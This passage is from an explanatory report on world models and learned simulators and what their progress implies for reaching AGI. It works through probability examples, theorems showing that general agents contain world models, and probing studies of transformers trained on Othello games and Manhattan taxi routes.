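# From world models to artificial general intelligence: what progress in learned simulators implies about the remaining hurdles

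## What world models, learned simulators and AGI are, and the argument that connects them

A world model predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent (a person, a robot or a program). Engineers have long written such models by hand. Recent interest is in models that neural networks learn from data, often video, and especially in learned simulators. A learned simulator is a world model that is trained on data and that an agent can run forward step by step and act in. Google's Genie, for example, turns a prompt into a scene that a user can walk around in.

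Many of the people building these systems want to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* reports that Yann LeCun, then at Meta, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yoshua Bengio of the Quebec institute Mila all regard world models as essential to AI that is truly smart. Investors have also funded this work. 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese adaptation of a New Scientist article, puts the early funding of World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, at $230 million, and that of LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, at more than $1 billion. It is harder to say whether better simulators bring AGI nearer, partly because the argument that they do depends on several separate, unstated claims.

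### From a falling glass to a transition model

According to 蒋's article, a chatbot asked what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table will talk about potential energy and stress waves, while a five-year-old would say that the glass broke. Both answers are descriptions. A video of the fall holds more detail, but it records only one push. The predictions that matter here depend on the push. A gentle enough push leaves the glass on the table. Ignoring air resistance, a glass that leaves a 75-centimetre-high table at half a metre per second lands about 20 centimetres from the edge, and one that leaves at one metre per second lands about 39 centimetres away.

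People rely on such predictions without noticing them. Ημέρα's *Καλή η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, αλλά γιατί δεν μπορεί να σκεφτεί* (2026) describes someone who lifts an empty glass believing it is full. The glass shoots upwards because they were prepared for a heavier one, and the surprise leads them to correct both their movement and their estimate of the weight.

The vocabulary for all this comes from the partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts in an environment it cannot fully see. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, builds the whole subject up from it. The state is the complete situation at one moment, including every object with its position and speed. The agent never receives the state itself. It receives an observation, such as a camera image, and responds with an action. A policy is the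 rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it has observed. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, once the present state and the action are fixed:

p(next state | state, action)

Suppose a robot in a two-room flat has two actions, "stay" and "cross", and the door between the rooms sticks one time in ten. The transition model is then a table of eight numbers.

| Room now | Action | Chance of left room next | Chance of right room next |
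|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Stay | 1 | 0 |
| Left | Cross | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Right | Stay | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Cross | 0.9 | 0.1 |

A program could learn this table by counting. If 900 of 1,000 recorded attempts to cross succeeded, the program would arrive at the figure of 0.9. Nobody could write out the table for a kitchen full of objects, so a neural network takes its place.

Suppose the robot starts on the left and has to be on the right after two steps. Running the model forward produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps. The chance of success is 0.9 for "cross, then stay" and 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "cross, then cross". Comparing the two before moving is planning. If the robot instead follows a policy of checking which room it is in after the first step, and crossing again only if the door stuck, its chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, which is higher than with either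 fixed plan.

That last figure assumes that the robot can tell where it is. If its sensor identifies the correct room only 80% of the time and reads "left" after one crossing, the chance that the robot is still on the left is 0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31. The robot should therefore stay put, since it has a 0.69 chance of already being on the right and crossing again would cut that to about 0.35. A policy based only on the latest reading would wrongly cross again, which is one reason Zhu defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions.

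### Three things that people call a world model

The phrase "world model" covers at least three kinds of object. One is a simulator that generates observations. It takes the frames so far and a command, such as a key press or a motor signal, and produces the next frame. For the falling glass, it has to render every shard.

Another kind of model predicts latent states. An encoder first compresses the image into a latent state, a list of numbers that should keep what matters and drop the rest. The model then predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. LeCun prefers this approach, and his design for it is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). He argues that a person who imagines a glass breaking does not work out where each splinter will land.

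People also use "world model" for knowledge held within an agent's network, with no separate predictor that could be extracted and run. Zhu treats language models as implicit world models in this sense. They are trained only to predict the next word, but the text they learn from is full of actions and their results. Continuing "she let go of the glass and it" requires predicting a consequence, while continuing "the glass lay in pieces because she" requires inferring the action that led to it. The same training therefore gives the network practice in both, though experiments are needed to show how much of either ability it retains.

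World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by Li and her team, divides the field by output instead. Renderers output pixels for human eyes, simulators output the state itself in a form a program can compute on, and planners output actions. Genie 3 is a renderer in this scheme, but it is a learned simulator in the sense given above because a user can act in it. World Labs warns that the city in a generated drone shot may look flawless from the air but fall apart when someone tries to drive through it. This warning applies to many systems that others call simulators.

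Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) objects that the scheme classifies models by their outputs without defining what a model is, since one internal representation might produce pixels, states or actions. It defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. The distinction matters in practice because a video generator can produce convincing futures while losing track of whatever is out of view, and a system that generates poor images can still represent exactly what a robot needs.

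*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for a world model to be usable for making decisions. Its rollouts must stay usable over many steps. Changing the action must change the predicted future in a stable and sensible way. The predicted futures must also obey the laws of the domain, such as the laws of mechanics or the rules of a piece of software. A model can meet one condition and fail another. For example, the paper mentions coherent rollouts that are unaffected by the action.

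A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects in a video game, can meet all three within its range. A harder push makes the simulated glass land further away. But programmers wrote its equations, so it is a world model only in the broad sense and not a learned simulator. It also covers only the objects and forces someone has entered.

A film generator that continues an opening image but accepts no actions is harder to classify. It predicts how a scene will change, and the word "usually" in the definition allows it to count as a world model, but it fails the condition about actions. In the two-room example, a forecaster trained on recordings in which the robot chose "cross" half the time, without being shown the choices, would learn that the robot changes rooms with probability 0.45. That figure is accurate across the recordings, but it doesn't help a robot decide between staying,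 which gives a probability of 0, and crossing, which gives 0.9.

The chatbot that describes a fall may or may not be working as a world model. One fluent paragraph can't show which, because a chatbot can describe a typical fall without modelling this one. A better test is to vary the case (a softer push, a steel cup, a wet table) and check whether the answers change correctly. A chatbot that passed across a wide range of cases would be working as a world model through text, whatever its internal structure.

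In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives before acting. According to Quanta Magazine, he considered this ability to model external events the fundamental feature of both nervous systems and calculating machines.

Modern usage has drifted far from that. According to Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models*, some video and augmented-reality researchers use the term for a map of a scene over time, while people pursuing AGI mean something much larger, a model of how reality works. AsiaOne reported in June 2026 that LeCun had said the term is turning into a buzzword.

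Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the sharpest complaint about the term "world model", though she does not reject the idea itself. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world*, Mitchell (2023) wrote that current systems seemed to lack rich internal models that reflect the causes of events and not just correlations among them. Three years later, according to 蒋, she finds that the term now stands for whatever existing AI cannot do. She worries that the field will use it to cover every gap between current systems and AGI, when nobody has settled what a world model should model.

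Her complaint matters for the argument below because if "world model" means whatever current AI lacks, then it is true by definition that current AI lacks one and that adding one would produce AGI. These claims are informative only if the term is limited to predicting what happens next.

### What counts as AGI, and what counts as a hurdle

According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind. Writers have never agreed on what the term covers. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng describes a system that can learn any mental task a typical human can perform. An article in The Conversation gives a more demanding definition, under which AGIs must interact effectively with people and with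 each other in varied physical environments and social contexts.

How much simulators matter for AGI depends on which definition is used. Under Ng's definition, a system with no body could qualify by doing law, mathematics and accounting. A kitchen simulator would then matter only to the extent that mental tasks draw on a sense of space and objects, or that practice in a simulator improves reasoning elsewhere. The definition in The Conversation also requires physical tasks such as washing up. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* points out that a person can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but cannot sweep a floor that way. Robots need enormous amounts of practice, and practice on real floors is slow, so a good simulator is almost indispensable under this definition.

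IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* lists physical understanding among the requirements for AGI, which is a weaker requirement than physical skill. "The full range of human cognitive abilities" seems to require about the same. A system could qualify without hands, but probably not without the knowledge that lets a person predict what will happen when they push something.

World models still matter if AGI is defined by mental abilities alone, because an environment need not be physical. Chu and colleagues count software, social life and scientific experiments as worlds with their own laws. An agent that files a form, for example, has to anticipate what the form will trigger. Simulators that learn from video, which have attracted most of the attention, matter less under this definition.

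In this report, a hurdle is a missing ability that a system needs before it counts as AGI. Scale, meaning more data, more computing power and larger networks, may be enough to overcome some hurdles. Others need a method that nobody has yet. Researchers disagree about whether scale is enough to produce world models. According to Quanta Magazine, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself inside a network given enough video, 3D simulation and other data beyond text, whereas LeCun expects to need an entirely new architecture. Danijar Hafner, who led work on Dreamer 4, a DeepMind agent that practises the video game Minecraft inside its own learned model of the game, says in 蒋's article that the framework already exists but lacks data, computing power and large-scale deployment. In the same article, Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts that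 scale alone could reproduce the richness of human world models. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, has a similar reservation about the commercial bet that superhuman AI could emerge from patterns in language at sufficient scale.

If only scale is missing, trends in cost and performance help estimate how long the remaining progress will take, but they are almost no help in predicting when someone will have a new idea. Problems of scale can also be hard to solve. World Labs reports that 3D data with explicit geometry and material properties is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video, and more computing power alone does not fix that shortage.

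### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the route from better simulators to AGI comes to this:

1. General competence needs a model of what actions lead to.
2. Today's language-based systems lack an adequate one.
3. Learned simulators can supply it.
4. Agents can turn it into competence outside the simulator.
5. No other hurdle of comparable size remains.

If all five premises hold, progress in learned simulators is progress on the main thing that separates present systems from AGI. Few people assert all five. Hafner comes close when he says that a system able to represent the rules by which the world works is already very close to AGI. LeCun treats a world model as a key component of an intelligent system but not the whole of it, so he doesn't need premise 5. Someone who gave each premise a probability of 0.8, and treated them as independent, would give all five together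 a probability of about 0.33. The premises are surely not independent, but the calculation is a good reason not to move straight from an impressive demonstration to the conclusion.

Premise 1 does not specify where the model has to be. If knowledge in an agent's network is enough, a laboratory might get it as a by-product of training on other things, without building a simulator. In premise 2 the contested word is "adequate". Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that a language model "already has a very good world model", then said that how to build a system that updates its understanding as new input arrives is a big open problem. She can accept that the model has the knowledge and still deny that it is adequate. Premises 3 and 4 are also separate claims. A robot trained in a simulator that gets the physics of glasses right might still drop them, because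 the real gripper slips in a way that the simulated one did not.

Google DeepMind's version of the argument draws mainly on premises 3 and 4. Mint explains the case for Project Genie, which Google released in January 2026, using the example of a robotic shopkeeper. Such a robot would need billions of hours of training data, far more than anyone could easily collect in real shops. A model that generates interactive worlds on request could provide unlimited hours, and if the worlds are accurate enough, the robot can train itself in them. The argument therefore depends on whether the generated shops behave like real ones, and whether the robot can apply what it learns there in a real shop. It relies little on premise 2, because even if a language model could predict how glasses fall, a robot would still need practice handling them.

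In remarks reported by AsiaOne, LeCun defines a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". According to 蒋, he cannot see how a system without that foresight could count as a true agent, which is premise 1. Premise 2 is his criticism, as Quartz summarises it, that language models lack any internal representation of how reality works. He does not think that generating realistic spaces is the remedy. Mint reports that he considers the focus on real spaces a distraction, since many AI systems will have to navigate personnel systems and legal documents instead of shops.

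Different evidence would therefore weaken each version. Proof that language models predict consequences well would seriously damage LeCun's case but leave DeepMind's largely intact. DeepMind's case would suffer if robots trained in generated shops could not function in real ones, though LeCun could reply that his case never depended on generated shops.

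## Must a generally capable agent contain a world model?

The best-known case against premise 1 comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, whose *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He built them from "activity producers" that ran in parallel, each connected directly to the world through perception and action. These exchanged little information with one another, so no central part of the robot held a description of the office for the rest to consult. Such a robot does not have to remember where the chairs were if it can look again. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, sum up Brooks's position as the claim that the world is its own best model.

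This explains behaviour well when the current sensor readings contain everything that matters. A robot that turns away whenever its range sensor reads less than 30 centimetres will get across a cluttered office, even after someone moves the desks, whereas a robot that relied on a stored map would first have to notice that the map was out of date. The rule is no help when the right move depends on something no sensor currently shows, such as whether the door at the end of the corridor will open.

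Brooks opposed less than his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, suggests. A later historical review with the same title quotes him opposing the assumption that an intelligent system needs an objective model in which it identifies individual objects and tracks them over time. It also quotes his complaint that critics read him as advocating no representation at all. Richens and colleagues address a stronger claim, that every kind of intelligent behaviour can come from "model-free" agents, which learn what to do without learning a separate model of what will happen. They concede that experience has largely supported this claim, since model-free agents now generalise across many tasks.

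Conant and Ashby's "good regulator" theorem of 1970 was an earlier attempt to prove that a good controller must model its environment, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Richens and colleagues point out that it establishes only that a controller which keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond deterministically, and that it counts this response as a model. A controller that does the same thing in every state can therefore qualify.

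### The environment, the goals and the standard of competence

The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other through some sequence of actions, and it must see the true state at each step. The two-room flat with the sticking door meets all these conditions if the robot's sensor is perfect.

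A goal consists of a set of acceptable situations and a time limit, which is "now", "at the next step" or "eventually". Goals can be combined into a sequence that the agent must complete in order. The number of goals in the sequence is its depth, so "reach the right-hand room, then return to the left" has depth two. Goals or sequences can also be joined by "or", which lets the agent choose between them, and the depth is then that of the longest alternative. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. To choose well, the robot needs at least a rough estimate of how likely each option is to succeed.

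Bounded regret defines competence relative to the best possible agent. An agent with failure rate δ must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least (1 − δ) times the highest attainable probability. If a perfect maintenance robot would succeed 80% of the time, one with δ = 0.25 must succeed at least 60% of the time. Bad luck that no agent could avoid does not count against it. The agent may not choose at random, but it can be built or trained in any way.

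### How an agent's choices reveal the probabilities

The proof uses goals that make the agent bet on how often an action will succeed. Suppose the robot in the flat must try the door ten times from the left-hand room, and its goal has two branches. It succeeds by getting through at most k times if its first action is "stay", or more than k times if its first action is "cross". The first action only commits the robot to a branch. The robot can't then affect how often the door sticks, so its chances on either branch follow from the door's success rate of 0.9 and the binomial distribution.

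| k | Chance of getting through at most k times | Chance of getting through more than k times |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The best possible robot bets on "more than k" up to k = 8 and switches to "at most k" at k = 9. Dividing 9 by the ten attempts gives 0.9, the probability in the transition table. An observer can therefore work out the door's reliability from the robot's first moves, without watching the door. If the door opened only half the time, the switch would come at k = 5. A robot that wrongly assumed this would bet on "at most 5" and win about twice in a thousand tries, when "more than 5" would almost always have won. A robot that does well at these goals must therefore switch near the right value of k.

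A less competent agent has some slack. With δ = 0.5, the robot could still bet on "more than 9", because 0.35 is over half of 0.65. The switch would then come at ten and the estimate would be 1 instead of 0.9. Richens and colleagues bound the error that such slack allows. If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then for any maximum depth n greater than 1

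|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Trying a transition ten times takes a goal of depth 21, since each attempt adds two sub-goals and the opening move adds one. For the door, with P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.18 / (20 × 0.9)) = 0.1. A hundred attempts take a goal of depth 201, which lowers the bound to √(0.18 / (200 × 0.9)), or about 0.032. At the same depth, an agent with δ = 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, still has a bound of about 0.095. Poor performance on long tasks can therefore imply about as much knowledge of the door as good performance on short ones.

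The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a cup slips from a gripper once in a hundred lifts, an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 201 has an error bound of 0.0105, which is larger than the 0.01 probability of a slip. The theorem therefore allows a generally competent agent to treat the slip as impossible.

### The experiments, and agents with only immediate goals

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then recovered the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a procedure that was simpler than the one in the proof but had weaker guarantees. The mean errors for three amounts of experience were as follows.

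| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals made the estimates recovered from well-trained agents more accurate but made little difference for the others, presumably because the method can't recover estimates more accurate than the agent's own. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant that the theorem's guarantee did not strictly apply to any of them. The average error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the goal depth that agents could handle at an average regret of 0.04.

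However, these agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to plan. The experiment therefore shows only that the procedure can extract a model from an agent known to have one. A more interesting test of Brooks's position would have been whether a model forms in a network trained only to act.

A second theorem in the paper concerns agents whose goals must all be met at the next step. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly, its choices place no bound on the transition probabilities, because it only needs to rank its actions. A robot that wants to be in the right-hand room one step from now should choose "cross" whether the door sticks one time in ten or nine times in ten. In the extreme case where all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so the agent's choices give no information about the probabilities.

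The theorem is consistent with much of what Brooks's approach explains. Turning away from an obstacle is close to a next-step goal, and a rule connecting sensor to motor can handle it without any estimate of probabilities. The theorem applies when an agent must compare courses of action that each take several steps.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a sufficiently competent agent's policy contains enough information to determine the transition probabilities to within some error. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not settle whether the agent uses a model for planning. A robot could, for example, consist of nothing but an enormous table listing the right action for every combination of goal and history. An observer could recover the figure of 0.9 for the door from that table, yet the robot would only look up rows, without predicting anything or running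 a rollout. The theorem requires only that a person or training process obtained the information needed to fill in the table.

It also does not follow that anyone must build a separate simulator. The paper concludes that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since the difficulty of learning a model is unavoidable. The first claim is right if "model-free" means that the agent never acquires the information in a world model. The second is less certain, because training an agent on tasks might be the most efficient way for it to learn the model, and the difficulty would then be no reason to abandon model-free methods.

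The theorem shows that a model is necessary for general competence, but not that it is sufficient. A chess program containing only the rules has a perfect transition model, because the rules specify exactly what each move does to the board. It still plays badly unless it can also search possible continuations or judge them well. In the small environments of the theorem, an accurate model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, but doing so can take more computation than is feasible. Richens and colleagues accordingly describe training a general agent as at least as hard as learning an accurate model, and possibly much harder.

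The objection that the result is nearly circular has some force. Betting on whether a door will open more than eight times out of ten is close to stating how often it opens, so competence at such bets is almost knowledge of the probability by definition. One can reply that competence at all goals of a given depth already includes these bets, and that ordinary tasks contain similar gambles, such as the choice between repairing the machine and finding the engineer. But an agent that did well on ordinary tasks and badly on artificial bets would fall outside the theorem, and the paper does not show that real agents are not like this.

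### Real robots and office assistants

A household robot can't see inside a closed cupboard, and an office assistant that reads e-mail can't see what the senders think, so the assumption of full observation fails for both. Two papers from 2026 drop that assumption and reach rather different results.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, first extends the theorem to agents that randomise their choices. The result requires their failure rate to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing can already get at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the two bets. The bound is also looser for these agents. For the door with δ = 0.1, it is about 0.27 at ten attempts and 0.054 at a hundred, compared with 0.1 and 0.032 for an agent that never randomises.

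Cifuentes then proves that the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the true state, even if every state looks identical. He finds this odd, and explains it by how he states the goals. They refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. After the opening bet, it can wander at random until it has made enough attempts, since no goal penalises delay. He notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. For the office assistant, a goal about the real state would be "get the manager to agree", and a goal about observations would be "receive an e-mail saying yes". An assistant judged on the second goal has to predict e-mails, and may learn about the manager only what shows up in them.

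*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) defines goals in terms of observations. Its tests have the form "if you carry out these actions, will you then see this?", and the agent bets yes or no. To perform well, the agent must keep a memory that distinguishes any two histories that require opposite, confident bets. Good performance does not generally reveal the hidden transition model, however, because different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations.

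The two-room robot with the 80% reliable sensor shows why. In one history, the robot has stayed on the left and reads "left". In another, it has tried once to cross and also reads "left", although it is probably on the right. It must bet on whether the next reading will be "right" if it stays put. The probability is 0.2 in the first history and about 0.62 in the second, so it should bet "no" in the first and "yes" in the second. A robot that remembers only the latest reading has to make the same bet in both. If it always bets "no", its success rate in the second history is more than a third below the best attainable. Nayebi proves that every memory that merges such pairs of histories causes a loss of this kind.

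Simple yes-or-no bets reveal only which outcome is more likely. To recover the 0.62, an observer has to let the robot choose between the same bet and lotteries with various known odds, and find the odds at which its preference changes. Nayebi shows that an observer can recover the robot's predictions if its average regret on these bets is low, though a complete model of how those predictions change over time requires further assumptions.

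The original theorem also assumes that the agent can return to any state, because its bets involve trying the same transition repeatedly. A robot that has knocked a glass off a table and broken it can't return to the earlier state, nor can an assistant that has sent an e-mail. Cifuentes keeps the assumption. Nayebi needs it for his results on full observation but not for those on partial observation, where each test starts from whatever history the agent has reached. These latter results therefore apply better to places like kitchens and offices, although they guarantee less.

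The range of goals is another difficulty, because it includes goals that nobody would give an office assistant, such as "at most seven successes in ten attempts", which covers every possible order of those successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that simpler alternatives are enough. The robot in the flat might choose between getting through the door many times in a row and having it stick once. The probability of twenty-one consecutive crossings is 0.109, which is higher than the 0.1 chance of sticking, but the probability of twenty-two is 0.098, which is lower. A perfect agent would therefore switch its choice between twenty-one and twenty-two, and that switch is enough to place the door's success rate between about 0.897 and 0.901. For agents that don't randomise, the error falls faster with depth than in the original bound, and the agent has to be good at far fewer goals.

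Requiring competence at every one of these goals is still demanding for a real system, which will do well at many tasks and fail outright at a few. Nayebi requires low regret only on average, which is more realistic but gives a weaker guarantee. In the original theorem, any failure rate below 1 permits an arbitrarily accurate model if the goals are deep enough, whereas his bound on the average error can never be smaller than the average regret, however deep the goals are. The bound also covers only the average over transitions, so a robot could satisfy it with accurate estimates for a thousand harmless transitions and a badly wrong estimate for one involving hot oil.

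All these results concern an agent in one environment, but generality usually means coping with new ones. Zhu describes a generalist agent as one that enters different kitchens and offices without being told how each works, and has to learn this from its own history. If we treat the unknown kitchen as a hidden part of the state, Nayebi's results apply, and the agent's memory must distinguish two kitchens whenever the difference between them would reverse a confident bet. Before it enters a kitchen, the agent needs the ability to learn the relevant probabilities more than it needs the probabilities themselves.

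An agent may also need more causal knowledge to cope with changes in its environment. Suppose that a kettle's light and its heating element always come on in the same step. The transition table is identical whether the light's circuit powers the element or the element's circuit powers the light, and a robot can achieve every goal in that kitchen without knowing which. To cope with a kettle whose bulb is broken, however, it needs to know. Richens and colleagues draw this conclusion by combining their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt, which shows that agents that adapt to many shifts in their environment must have learned a causal model.

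### What premise 1 is worth if models arise as a by-product

Premise 1 is well supported as a claim about information. An agent that handles varied goals over many steps must have learned a lot about the effects of its actions. The work on partial observation weakens that conclusion but does not overturn it. How much the agent must have learned depends on its tasks. As Nayebi observes, no theorem can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

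On this reading, the premise gives little support to building a separate simulator, since an agent trained for competence may learn a world model anyway. The remaining case for a separate model is practical. Richens and colleagues mention that agents with explicit models can learn from less data and plan with standard methods, and that people can inspect the model to check whether a plan is safe. These advantages matter a great deal for a robot that can cause damage while it learns, but less for software that can practise on copies of a database.

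The premise also gives reason to doubt premise 2. If broad competence over long tasks requires a world model, every gain that language-based systems make on such tasks is evidence that they have acquired more of one. As those systems improve, it becomes harder to defend both of LeCun's claims, that real agents need foresight and that language models lack it. Failure is more ambiguous, because an agent may lack a world model, or it may know what its actions lead to and still plan badly. Distinguishing these explanations requires tests of what language models have learned.

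## Do language models already contain a good enough world model?

Premise 2 is that today's language-based systems lack an adequate model of the consequences of actions. LeCun, its best-known defender, argues that text leaves out most of what the senses supply, that errors accumulate as an answer grows longer, and that a system that only continues text cannot foresee what its actions will do. These claims need separate answers.

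### What text leaves out

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). For example, people write that a glass fell and broke, but they seldom write how hard somebody pushed it or how far it slid first. A child who has pushed a few hundred objects has seen and felt both.

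But the amount of data is a poor measure of what a learner can get from it. A child's view of a room barely changes from one moment to the next, whereas people mostly write down what they think is worth recording. Text also contains general laws. A language model that has learned the formula for a falling body can work out where the glass will land from its speed at the table's edge, which few children could do. However, the formula doesn't give the speed that a push of the hand will produce.

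Adding pictures to the training data only partly closes this gap. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview from July 2026, notes that language models have seen plenty of cars and memorised every book about driving, yet cannot drive. Its writer learned in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driving software learned from experience, but it has needed more than 200 million miles. The part of LeCun's claim about data that still holds is therefore mostly about practice. Watching and reading do not replace practice, and present methods need far too much of it.

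### Whether errors accumulate

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the slides in which LeCun turned this into a formula. Suppose that each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

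P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the error rate per token is e = 0.01, a 100-token answer, about a paragraph, is correct with probability 0.99^100, or 0.37. At 500 tokens, the probability falls to 0.0066, or about one answer in 150. A model would need an error rate of roughly one token in 4,700 to get nine out of ten 500-token answers right.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether real systems' errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Both assumptions matter. For example, a model could write 99 of every 100 answers without error and get every token wrong in the other one. Its average error rate per token would still be 0.01, but its chance of a correct answer would be 0.99 at any length.

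Suppose instead that the errors remain independent, but a program tests the text after every 100 tokens, as a proof checker might. If the model gets up to ten attempts at each passage, it succeeds at one with probability 0.99 and at five in a row with probability 0.95, compared with 0.0066 without the checker. This assumes that the checker catches every error, and most kinds of writing have no such checker.

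Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun himself called his argument's assumption of independent errors a strong one in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether training might instead pull a model back towards the truth. A weaker version of the argument is easier to defend. Majumdar (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that every task has a ceiling on reliability that no model can exceed, and that generating an answer token by token lowers that ceiling further, at a rate that depends on how the tokens are correlated. If so, errors accumulate, but no single exponential describes every task.

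The formula also has little to do with language in particular, since it also applies to a learned simulator that predicts each frame from its own earlier frames. And a system can have a good internal model and still produce unreliable output.

Premise 2 depends more on LeCun's claim about foresight. A chatbot could choose an action because people in its training text usually chose it in similar circumstances, without predicting any result. It could also write out several options and their likely consequences before choosing, which would be a rollout in words. Such a rollout is only as good as its predictions, so it matters what a network learns about the world behind its training sequences.

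### Othello boards and Manhattan streets

Board games offer a clean way to test this. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next move in transcripts of Othello games. They then trained a probe, a small classifier used to read a fact from a network's internal activity, to recover the position on the board. The probe did well, and the networks' predicted moves were nearly always legal. The networks had formed something like an internal board from lists of moves alone.

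Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking whether a model's moves are legal is too easy a test. They imagine a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one at random, without using any information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

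They therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes bring a taxi to the same corner with the same destination, exactly the same onward routes should be possible after each. The compression score is the share of such cases in which a model treats the two routes this way. For routes that end in different situations, distinction scores measure how well the model identifies the onward routes that are possible after one but not the other.

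The experiment used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest path, another followed the shortest path after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third consisted of random walks. The researchers trained transformers from scratch on each set to predict the next turn.

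| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the right intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks scored very well on the older tests. The first found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Adding errors at the same rate to routes from the true map produced a much more accurate reconstruction, so occasional errors could not explain the false streets and flyovers.

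The researchers tested the practical consequences with detours. At each turn, with a set probability, they replaced the network's choice with another legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination. With random detours at 1% of turns, the share of valid rides by the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with detours at half of all turns it fell to zero. The random-walk network still completed 74% of rides when the researchers replaced three turns in four at random, and 51% when they forced the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability.

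Othello gave a similar result. A network trained on synthetic games scored well on the new measures and kept playing almost perfectly after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Vafa and colleagues also tested chatbots on puzzles about seating people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21. The chatbots tested date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

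### The map was there after all

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas offered a different reading of the taxi study in *World Modeling in Transformers*, after examining the internal activity of the network trained on random walks. For each intersection, they averaged the activity whenever the taxi was there and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in the activity that represents that intersection. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

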